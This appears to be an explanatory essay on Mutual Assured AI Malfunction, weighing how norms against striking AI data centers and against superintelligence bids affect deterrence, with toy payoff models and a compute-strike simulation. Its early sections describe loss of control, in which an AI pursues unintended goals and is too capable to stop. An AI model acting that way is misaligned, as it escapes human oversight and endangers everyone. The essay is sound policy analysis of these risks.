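# Norms against attacking AI facilities and the deterrence of superintelligence bids by threat of sabotage

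## What are the two norms, and what threat lies between them?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to, and governments have begun to treat the prospect as a matter of national security. Under a proposal from March 2025, states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build it. Whether the threat works depends partly on which acts the world considers shameful. A government would find the threat harder to carry out if attacking data centers became shameful, and easier to defend if trying to build superintelligence did.

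A superintelligence bid is an attempt by a state, or by a company under its protection, to build superintelligence before others or without their consent. The definition includes companies because they run most of the leading projects. A project that the major powers had agreed on would not count as a bid.

### Two fears about superintelligence

Rivals have reason to want to stop a bid because the bidder might come to dominate them or might lose control of what it built.

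The fear of domination starts from military research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence as a way to speed up every future weapons program at once. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.) The paper calls the lesser of two grades of advantage "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A state with the greater advantage, a "strategic monopoly", could also neutralize those deterrents, for instance by finding the submarines and mobile launchers needed for retaliation, or by building an impenetrable missile defense.

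*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even against a superintelligent opponent. It also cites analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. But even unfounded fears of a disarming first strike might make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

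Loss of control threatens everyone, including the winner of the race. An AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended and be too capable for them to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard this as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and think human extinction would probably follow. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. Rendall and colleagues think nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones, but they consider the danger serious enough to be a reason against racing.

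Hendrycks and colleagues trace both fears to what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. That lead could give one state superintelligence before others had time to respond. The recursion could also move too fast for the people in charge to control, and they could not rehearse its later stages without risking disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion run at full speed would likely end in loss of control.

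Competition makes caution harder. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of the AI if the alternative were falling behind.

A rival therefore has reason to be alarmed whether the bid succeeds or fails, and promises of good conduct do little to calm it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They add that a recursion would worry even the bidder's allies, because a loss of control would endanger them too.

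### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call a regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) if any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage here means deliberately disabling a rival's AI project by any means, from covert interference to bombing. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a nuclear exchange would have been catastrophic for both superpowers.

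The proposal partly describes the world as it already stands, with MAIM as the default. The largest data centers sit above ground, where nobody can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get at it. On this account, governments can arrive at MAIM without a treaty, just by recognizing that each can disable the others' projects. This idea has a Cold War precedent in "existential deterrence", which Freedman describes in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* as the idea that nuclear weapons induced caution simply by existing in usable form.

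But the word "default" covers both the engineering claim that data centers are vulnerable and the much less certain political prediction that governments will exploit that vulnerability.

The rest of the proposal is advice on how to keep the standoff stable. States should build large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defenses. They should permit inspections, so that rivals can tell a destabilizing project from a data center that serves ordinary consumers. They should state in advance what sabotage they might resort to, and in what order.

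Strategists of the 1960s used the image of an escalation ladder, Freedman recounts, to show how a war might expand in stages, the earlier of which the two sides could still control. Hendrycks and colleagues' example for AI begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and finally broader hostilities, which include attacks on many data centers at once and threats against assets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They publicize the ladder because a government that knows its steps is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

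The idea of threatening AI projects with force predates MAIM. In 2023, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Such a strike would have enforced an agreement, whereas under MAIM in its minimal form there is no agreement and each state acts on its own judgment of what it cannot tolerate. MAIM's proponents nevertheless hope that the standoff will push states toward verification and then enforceable deals.

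Barnett and Scher describe much the same regime, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They expect it to slow AI development and to need little cooperation, but they rate its risk of war as high. They rate its stability as ambiguous because it lasts only while states can monitor and sabotage one another's projects. Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that such a regime would deter states at all.

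### Deterrence and its vocabulary

In Freedman's account, A deters B from taking some step by convincing B that it would lose more than it would gain. Since the early 1960s, strategists have distinguished two ways of doing this. In deterrence by punishment, A threatens to hurt B in return, for example by destroying B's cities if B invades. In deterrence by denial, A threatens to deprive B of the gain, for example by stopping B's army at the border.

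MAIM deters mostly by denial. A state that spends billions of dollars on a bid and then suffers sabotage has lost the prize it was after, even if it suffers no further harm. Punishment enters mainly at the top of the escalation ladder, with threats against assets unconnected to AI. MAD deters by punishment, since nuclear retaliation comes after the attack it was meant to prevent and undoes none of the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not depend on retaliation or even require the victim to learn who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a bid no matter who the saboteur is.

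A threat needs credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry it out. If B concludes that it can safely ignore A's threat, deterrence fails, however determined A is. During the Cold War, both allies and adversaries had reason to doubt American nuclear guarantees to Europe, because carrying them out would have invited Soviet retaliation against American cities.

The same difficulty applies to the upper rungs of the MAIM ladder, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". They accept that a government might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it saw a rival's AI improving itself quickly. Their doubt depends largely on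 the activity seeming harmless, and training an AI model looks like commerce or science. A widely held belief that a superintelligence bid is an outrage would change how such training looks, and so might change what a government would be willing to do about it.

The distinction between preventive and pre-emptive strikes also bears on legitimacy. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as military action to stop an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, and a pre-emptive strike as an attack in response to an obvious threat of attack. The difference is whether the danger is imminent. By these definitions, most of the action envisaged under MAIM is preventive, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the word "preemption" and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear development, which would also count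 as prevention by the same definitions. They justify the stronger word by arguing that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. That argument may hold for the last weeks of a successful recursion, but it is hard to apply to a half-built data center.

### Norms, stigma and taboos

A norm is a standard of right and wrong conduct that a community shares. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) separates the norm from the behavior that goes with it, defining the nuclear taboo as "the normative belief about the behavior" rather than the non-use of nuclear weapons itself. Similarly, states might leave one another's AI data centers alone for decades merely because strikes were risky, without any norm against strikes. Finding a norm therefore requires looking at how officials and publics talk, what international bodies resolve, and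 what governments feel obliged to explain.

No court or police force enforces most norms of this kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* describes the nuclear taboo as an unstated agreement that grows stronger as states adhere to it. A state that violates it might face military action or economic sanctions. Other leaders might also condemn it, or the United Nations might censure it, which are forms of stigma, the disgrace attached to an act and to whoever commits it.

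Stigma can also work before anyone breaks the norm, by changing what officials are willing to propose. American decision-makers once considered using tactical nuclear weapons in limited wars a plausible option, but by Tannenwald's account it became practically unthinkable. Treaties and declarations add to this effect even when they fall short of a ban, because each creates another forum in which a government would have to justify itself.

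Scholars have long disputed how much norms matter in war. Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, hold that norms merely reflect what powerful states want anyway. Tannenwald responds in *The Nuclear Taboo* that norms often do not determine outcomes, but they make some courses of action more likely and others less likely. The United States is a difficult case for the realist view because the taboo against using nuclear weapons developed even though the United States, a powerful state, opposed its creation for the first part of the nuclear era.

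A taboo is an especially forceful prohibition that concerns danger, and people expect awful or uncertain consequences for whoever breaks it. Tannenwald adds that people who hold a taboo take it for granted and do not recalculate each time whether to obey. She also says the nuclear taboo has a "bright line", which any use of a nuclear weapon would cross, changing the world for everyone. The taboo prohibits use, above all first use, but nuclear states may still own the weapons and openly prepare to fire them. A norm against strikes on AI facilities could likewise leave governments free to plan attacks that they would be ashamed to carry out.

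### The two norms stated

The norm against strikes is a shared expectation that attacking AI facilities is illegitimate. An AI facility is a data center that trains or runs AI, along with the power and cooling it depends on. The narrow version of the norm covers only strikes, meaning attacks with physical weapons, while the wide version covers all sabotage, including cyberattacks and covert interference. The narrow version therefore rules out far fewer of the steps on the MAIM ladder.

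| Rung of the ladder | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Outside the norm | Outside the norm |
| Covert sabotage | Outside the norm | Illegitimate |
| Overt cyberattack | Outside the norm | Illegitimate |
| Physical strike | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| Broader hostilities | Illegitimate where AI facilities are the target | Illegitimate where AI facilities are the target |

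The narrow version could become a bright line because it is clear whether a missile has hit a building. The wide version lacks that clarity because training runs also fail for innocent reasons and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, some forms of sabotage leave few signs of intrusion. Deterrence may work without a known culprit, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but no one can be disgraced for sabotage unless others know who did it.

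Some existing proposals point toward the wide version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States credibly commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state attacks American AI infrastructure. The recommendation also covers sabotage, coercion, and the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI. This is a plan for national deterrence rather than a norm. Still, when a great power announces penalties and then applies them, other governments can learn to treat the punished act as unacceptable.

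The norm against bids is a shared expectation that attempting to build superintelligence is illegitimate. Its clearest public expression is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it. A former British defence secretary argues similarly in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute.

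Supporters of such a norm object to different things. The *Statement* would rule out superintelligence for everyone until its conditions are met, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja object to the unilateral pursuit of dominance, which they say states could consider an act of war. They also propose a clearer threshold, the start of an intelligence recursion. Governments have not embraced either version. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and official rhetoric in Washington is at odds with the norm. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

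Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The norm against strikes makes that sabotage shameful, so a government that values its standing has a reason to hold back, and a rival that knows this has a reason to doubt the threat. The norm against bids makes the bid itself shameful, so the same government can present its sabotage as a response to wrongdoing. If both norms held, the bidder and the saboteur would both be condemned, and a government that saw a rival's recursion begin would have to decide whether it minded the rival's bid more than the disgrace of sabotaging it.

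## How would a norm against strikes weaken the threat?

A government deciding whether to stop a rival's superintelligence bid would weigh disgrace among several drawbacks. The rival's decision to bid depends on what it expects that government to do, so a norm that influences one of them can change how the other behaves. A small model can illustrate this, using invented numbers in arbitrary units that are no guide to what the United States or China would do.

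Other models of the race are more elaborate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the two countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. The model here gives each government a single decision, so that the effect of condemnation is easy to see.

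### Two decisions

Suppose at first that the only available form of sabotage is a strike, which both the narrow and the wide versions of the norm condemn. The threatening state attacks if

V > C + S

where V is the value to it of stopping the bid, C is the material cost of the attack, including the risk of escalation, and S is the cost of being condemned. S might consist of sanctions, allies who drift away, or the leaders' own unease. Strategists speak of self-deterrence when a state holds back because of its own fears about reputation, precedent or morality, and not because of an enemy's threat. A norm against strikes raises S.

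The bidder does not know V, because it can see that its rivals fear superintelligence but not how much this particular government does. Suppose it thinks V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, and knows that C is 60. The credibility of the threat is the probability of an attack, p, which is then the share of the range above 60 + S, or (140 − S)/200.

The bidder goes ahead if

(1 − pd)B − pL > 0

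where B is the value of the prize, d is the chance that an attack stops the project, and L is the further loss that an attack inflicts, such as wrecked equipment and wasted spending. Staying out is worth zero. Let B be 100, L be 150 and d be 0.8, leaving aside whether real attacks would stop a project that often. The left-hand side becomes 100 − 230p, which turns negative once p passes 100/230, or about 0.43. The threat can therefore deter even if the bidder thinks it will probably escape attack.

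| Situation | S | p | Value of bidding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm against strikes | 0 | 0.70 | −61 | Threat deters |
| Weak norm | 40 | 0.50 | −15 | Threat deters |
| Strong norm | 100 | 0.20 | +54 | Bid goes ahead |
| Strong norm, but others recognize the project as a bid and excuse the attack | 10 | 0.65 | −49.5 | Threat deters |

The last row adds a norm against bids, which brings S down from 100 to 10 and restores deterrence.

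The attacker may not know in advance whether others will see the project as a bid. If it thinks they will with probability r, its expected loss from condemnation is 10r + 100(1 − r). In this example, deterrence requires that loss to stay below about 53, so r has to be above about 0.52, slightly better than even odds. The threshold is the same if the attacker learns the others' verdict before it acts and only the bidder has to guess.

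### When the norm matters

Condemnation removes deterrence only near the threshold. Raising S from 0 to 50 lowers p from 0.70 to 0.45, and the bidder still stays out. Raising S to 55 lets the bid go ahead. If C were 120 instead of 60, the bid would go ahead even without a norm, because p would be only 0.40.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds a similar pattern in a model of who acquires dangerous AI capabilities. Export controls and other measures that raise the cost of acquisition change the calculation for actors near the margin. In practice, nobody knows where the margin lies. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study of when states might go to war over AI, judges the absolute probability of war to be low. If so, the 0.70 in the first row is too high. The study also finds that an attack is more likely when a state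 wants to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than when it wants to prevent a rival's. An attacker protecting its own monopoly would have trouble presenting its strike as a response to someone else's bid.

A norm against bids can lower S, as in the table, and perhaps also B. Hendrycks and Khoja expect S to fall as officials come to understand the stakes, and think governments will then find it easy to convince their own publics and other states that disrupting a rival's bid is justified. B would fall if others refused to trade or ally with a government that had built superintelligence against their wishes. Lowering B from 100 to 75 reduces the threshold for p to about 0.36 and the required r to about 0.35. But lowering B alone could not easily restore deterrence, since with S at 100 and p at 0.20, B would have to fall below about 36.

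B might not fall that far. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and that the usual penalties for breaking a promise may look small beside the gains from a decisive advantage. A bidder that expects to dominate everyone else has little reason to fear their later disapproval. The norm would probably have more effect on bidders that doubt they would win outright.

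Its effect on S depends on what other governments believe, not on what the attacker knows. An attacker might have excellent intelligence about a rival's project but be unable to publish it without exposing its sources. It would then face nearly full condemnation even though it was right. Barnett and Scher imagine states that retaliate against "norm-violating AI development" and police themselves to avoid provoking others, which assumes that states share some idea of what violates the norm. Who could certify that a project had violated it is a separate problem.

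### Cost and credibility

In the model, L and d determine how much an attack would hurt the bidder, while p is how likely the bidder thinks an attack is. Cold War strategists disagreed about whether deterrence depends mainly on the severity of a threatened attack or on its credibility. Some held that nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that even a small chance of it was enough to deter. Others thought that a threat no sane leader would carry out could not be relied on. Critics of President Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" argued that in a crisis it would force the United States to choose between surrender and suicide.

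A larger threatened loss can partly make up for lower credibility. If a strong norm lowers p to 0.20, the threat in the model still deters when L is above 420. A government could try to raise L by threatening something worse than the loss of a data center, but a larger attack would carry a greater risk of war and probably bring more condemnation, so C and S would rise and p would fall again. A strike limited to AI facilities cannot inflict anything like the damage of a nuclear war, so deterrence by such strikes depends more on credibility than nuclear deterrence does, and a norm against strikes reduces that credibility.

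A credible threat can also fail to deter because an attack would do the bidder too little harm. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues that a state loses its project whether it halts or is attacked. In the model, this means L is zero. Even if an attack is certain, the bidder then has a 20% chance of a prize worth 100, so bidding is still better than halting. No value of p can deter the bidder unless L is above 20.

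Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats tied to especially dangerous methods might also push it toward safer ones.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and looks at a race in which nobody can credibly threaten retaliation. For comparison, it first works out the prize that would just tempt a state into a nuclear first strike:

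(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a fixed loss from acting. If I is zero and D is 100, the prize has to be worth 100 when π is 0.5 and 900 when π is 0.1. The prize has to be larger when retaliation is more likely or more destructive.

In the paper's model of the AI race, the expected harm from a global catastrophe, D, doesn't affect whether a state should bid for superintelligence, because waiting does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. Even an enormous D therefore gives a state no reason to wait. A threat of sabotage would give it one, because a state that bid would risk a loss. A norm against strikes weakens the threat by making that loss less likely.

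### Covert sabotage

A government that fears condemnation can act in secret. Only the wide version of the norm covers covert sabotage, and even then others may not find out who was responsible.

The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* gives a diplomatic reason for secrecy: a state gains more allies when others see it as following international law and its opponents as breaking it. In a conversation for the Cato Institute, the political scientist Michael Poznansky discusses the "hypocrisy costs" of violating the principle of non-intervention. S also includes these costs.

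Secrecy works less well than this suggests, because people can draw conclusions without direct proof. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) model a leader who can act openly, covertly or both, and an audience that dislikes covert action. The audience knows what the leader wanted and considers how likely that outcome was without interference. If direct evidence would probably come out, leaders seldom act covertly and the audience gives them the benefit of the doubt. But if such evidence rarely comes out, an audience that sees the leader get the desired result without acting publicly infers a secret operation and punishes the leader as if it had proof.

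The leader can get around this with a cover story, an ineffective public action that offers another explanation for the result. Joseph and Malis cite American policy toward Cuba in 1960 and 1961. While the CIA was organizing exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, Eisenhower publicly cut off Cuban sugar imports and then broke off diplomatic relations. Intelligence analysts had privately judged that Castro would almost certainly survive the overt pressure through 1960. A government that meant to corrupt a rival's training run could likewise announce new export controls on chips and let the world attribute the failure to them. A single failed run would prove little, but several failures just as a project approached an intelligence recursion would be more suspicious.

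Suppose an attacker who acts covertly has a 30% chance of being blamed. The attacker's expected loss from condemnation then falls from 100 to 30, and p rises from 0.20 to 0.55. That would restore deterrence if covert sabotage were as damaging as a strike. But if sabotage had only a 50% chance of stopping the project and inflicted a further loss of 50, the value of bidding would be 100 − 100p, and the bid would go ahead at any p below 1. The attacker might also have to sabotage the project repeatedly, risking exposure each time.

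The bidder also has to expect the attack, even if it never learns who the attacker is. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain why this is harder to achieve with cyber operations than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can display its missiles without making them much less dangerous, because an enemy has no good defense against them. A cyberattack relies on a weakness that the target has not noticed, so revealing the attack gives the target a chance to fix the weakness. They conclude that cyber operations are better used than threatened. *Conceal or Reveal?* describes the same dilemma for secret military capabilities in general. A state has to reveal a capability to impress its adversaries, but doing so lets them counter it.

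States have partial remedies. An article in War on the Rocks proposes revealing one cyber tactic and giving it up, to hint at how many others remain. Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action* summarizes research finding that states often draw attention to their own covert operations to show resolve. A government that does this makes its threat easier to believe but gives up some of the deniability that kept S low.

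Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that better monitoring and cyberdefense could eventually eliminate the covert options. Threats would then depend on ballistic missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. At that point, even the narrow version of the norm would cover nearly all of the attacker's remaining options.

### Leaders who fear for national survival

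Condemnation matters less when leaders think their country's existence is at stake. Patell and Guest argue that governments afraid of an American AI monopoly could consider even a risk of nuclear war worth taking. If V ranged from 100 to 300 instead of 0 to 200, a norm with S at 100 would leave p at 0.70, its value without the norm. Leaders who expect their state to disappear also have less reason to care what others will think of it afterward.

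In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq openly and accepted condemnation with far less at stake. A review of Poznansky's work in Responsible Statecraft (2021) notes that his argument would predict a covert attempt at regime change, because the Bush administration had no authorization from the UN Security Council. The review adds that the United States has generally preferred to avoid the consequences of such flagrant violations. The case is therefore better evidence that S has limits than that it is negligible.

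Other factors also keep V low. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary. Patell and Guest therefore think modest reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking. In the model, reassurance lowers V and therefore p, which makes war less likely but also makes bidding safer. A norm against strikes has the same effect on p by raising S.

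### Attacks made by mistake

The discussion so far has assumed that the threatening state can recognize a bid for superintelligence, but real governments may not be able to. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could provoke premature attacks, but they blame the race itself and see inspections as part of the remedy.

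When a state mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence, condemnation can prevent a needless attack. In the model, seven out of ten false alarms lead to an attack when S is 0, and two out of ten when S is 100.

Mistaken attacks can also weaken deterrence, because a government has less reason to stay out of the race if it may be attacked anyway. Suppose a state that is not bidding still has a 50% chance of alarming its rival and, with no norm, a 35% chance of being attacked. If it loses 150 in an attack, staying out is worth −52.5 and bidding is worth −61, so the advantage of staying out shrinks to 8.5.

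Suppose both norms hold, so that S is 10 for an attack on a recognized bid and 100 for any other attack. The innocent state's chance of being attacked falls to 0.10, and staying out is worth −15. Bidding is worth −49.5, so the difference grows to 34.5. In this example, the two norms together deter bids better than neither would, because they protect states that stay out without doing much to protect those that bid.

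The result holds only if an attacker that mistakes a false alarm for a real bid foresees that others will disagree. A government convinced by faulty intelligence may instead expect others to approve, and attack as readily as if the bid were real.

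## How much deterrence is there to lose?

If threats of sabotage would not stop a superintelligence bid anyway, little is lost when a norm against strikes weakens them. Several critics of MAIM think the threats would fail, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of their objections in September 2025. Much of the dispute is about how governments would behave in a crisis, which nobody can measure beforehand. It is easier to estimate how quickly a country could replace destroyed computers, and a 2026 simulation does so.

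### Unclear red lines

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI advances by increments, and Wildeford and co-author Oscar Delaney ask which increment would lead China to attack an American project. They expect "salami slicing", in which a bidder advances by steps each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that a model built to excel at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A government that wanted to forbid this dangerous capability would therefore have to restrict much ordinary progress.

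Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, though they accept that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) would not work. They also think deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Rivals don't know exactly how destructive, yet none has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail, a rival can use a first, minor act of sabotage to signal that the bidder has gone too far.

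The power grid example also supports the critics. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to attack an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may protect data centers too. Being vague about which AI projects would provoke sabotage also makes condemnation of the attacker more likely. When third countries cannot agree on where the line was, they are less likely to recognize that a project crossed it, and the attacker then faces nearly the full penalty for breaking a norm against strikes.

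### Poor visibility

Rivals also have to notice when someone crosses the line. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, computing power and data centers, which governments can count most easily, are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

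The number of places to watch makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models openly. A government could also spread disinformation to make its project look less advanced than it is. Spying for early warning looks much like spying to steal the technology, so it can raise tensions.

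The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a superintelligence bid, or it might miss a new architecture that gave China a decisive lead. Arnold fears that each side would expect the other to attack on mere suspicion and conclude that it had to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger. That may mean MAIM doesn't cause it, but it does little to show that the threat deters, because a bidder that expects to escape notice has less to fear, whatever the reason its rivals fail to notice. They make a stronger case for deterrence when they point out that intelligence services already routinely spy on rival technology and that security at most AI labs is lax.

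Evidence from 2026 suggests the buildings are easy to see. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of American GDP. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the new "megacampuses" to become high-value military targets and data center hubs in new places to change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. The 2026 simulation projects that most of each country's computing power will stay concentrated in a few dozen sites.

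It is much harder to observe what happens inside a data center. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". It recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. A large new data center in China is therefore weak evidence of a bid for superintelligence. A government could use satellite images to choose targets and still not know whether it had any reason to attack them.

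### A recursion too fast to answer

A government that sees a recursion begin may still have no time to act. Abecassis argues that the start of a recursion is the latest possible point for a red line. An AI that develops software on its own would be acceptable, but it might soon produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would have to detect the change and respond before it did. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", which takes minutes, hours or days.

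Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave ample time for sabotage. If those projections are wrong, they add, inspections set up under MAIM could support an earlier red line. Abecassis also wants an earlier line, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centers, but doubts that MAIM offers a way to get there. MAIM's proponents expect threats of sabotage to win access for inspectors, but rivals would already need inspectors to monitor the line that those threats are meant to enforce. A state could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

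A slow transition would also make deterrence difficult, because a government could not point to a single moment when it had to attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He also sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden reversal of power.

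MAIM therefore fits best when a recursion is abrupt enough to alarm governments but lasts long enough for them to climb several rungs of the escalation ladder. A recursion lasting only a few weeks might force them to skip the lower rungs. Physical strikes, and a norm against them, would then matter more.

### What a bidder has left to lose

According to the RAND objection from the previous section, a state loses its project whether it halts or is attacked, so the further loss L from an attack is zero. Bidding for a prize B is then worth (1 − pd)B, which is positive unless an attack is certain to come (p = 1) and certain to succeed (d = 1).

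Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be nearly certain to succeed. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. An operator under a similar attack could limit the damage by switching off the power. In the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but Abecassis had never seen this halt AI development. Abecassis acknowledges that players' choices are limited evidence about what governments could do.

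A delayed project may still be worth having. Suppose a successful attack leaves the bidder with a share k of the prize, because it finishes later than planned. The value of bidding becomes

(1 − pd)B + pdkB − pL

With k at 0.5 and the other figures as before (B = 100, d = 0.8, L = 150), the bidder's expected gain is 100 − 190p. The threat deters only if p is above about 0.53, compared with 0.43 when a successful attack ended the project for good. If L is zero, the expected gain is 100 − 40p, so even a bidder certain of being attacked would expect to gain 60.

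But L is probably well above zero for a physical strike. A government that abandons its bid keeps its data centers and can use them for ordinary business, while one that is struck loses buildings and chips worth billions of dollars. A government whose training run is corrupted loses mostly time and electricity. The RAND objection is therefore strongest for covert sabotage, which the narrow version of the norm permits, and weakest for the strikes it condemns.

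Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would press on whatever the consequences if it expected a series of escalating responses. They add that a state which fortified its project, refused to negotiate and ignored early sabotage would at least have made its intentions plain. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might give up a bid to avoid losing a huge investment. But leaders who believed that coming second would mean subjugation might take risks they would normally refuse.

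### How long a strike would delay a project

The 2026 simulation tests how far strikes on computing power, or "compute", would set back the United States or China. It first assumes that a fixed amount of effective compute is needed to reach a milestone, such as superintelligence. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, so if a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, every existing chip counts double.

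The simulation then projects how much compute each country will have. It takes global growth from a published forecast and uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how compute is spread among sites. Those data are sparse for China, so the simulation bases China's share on separate estimates of supply and demand, which put it at about 14% of the world's compute. The share falls to 9% by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States has partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. Compute also drives progress in algorithms, because researchers need it to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that design and test experiments. An attack therefore slows progress in both compute and algorithms. The delay is how much later the country reaches the milestone than it would have without the attack.

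| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50–90% of existing compute, at the largest sites | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the old |
| Minimal, supply chain | The leading chip and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
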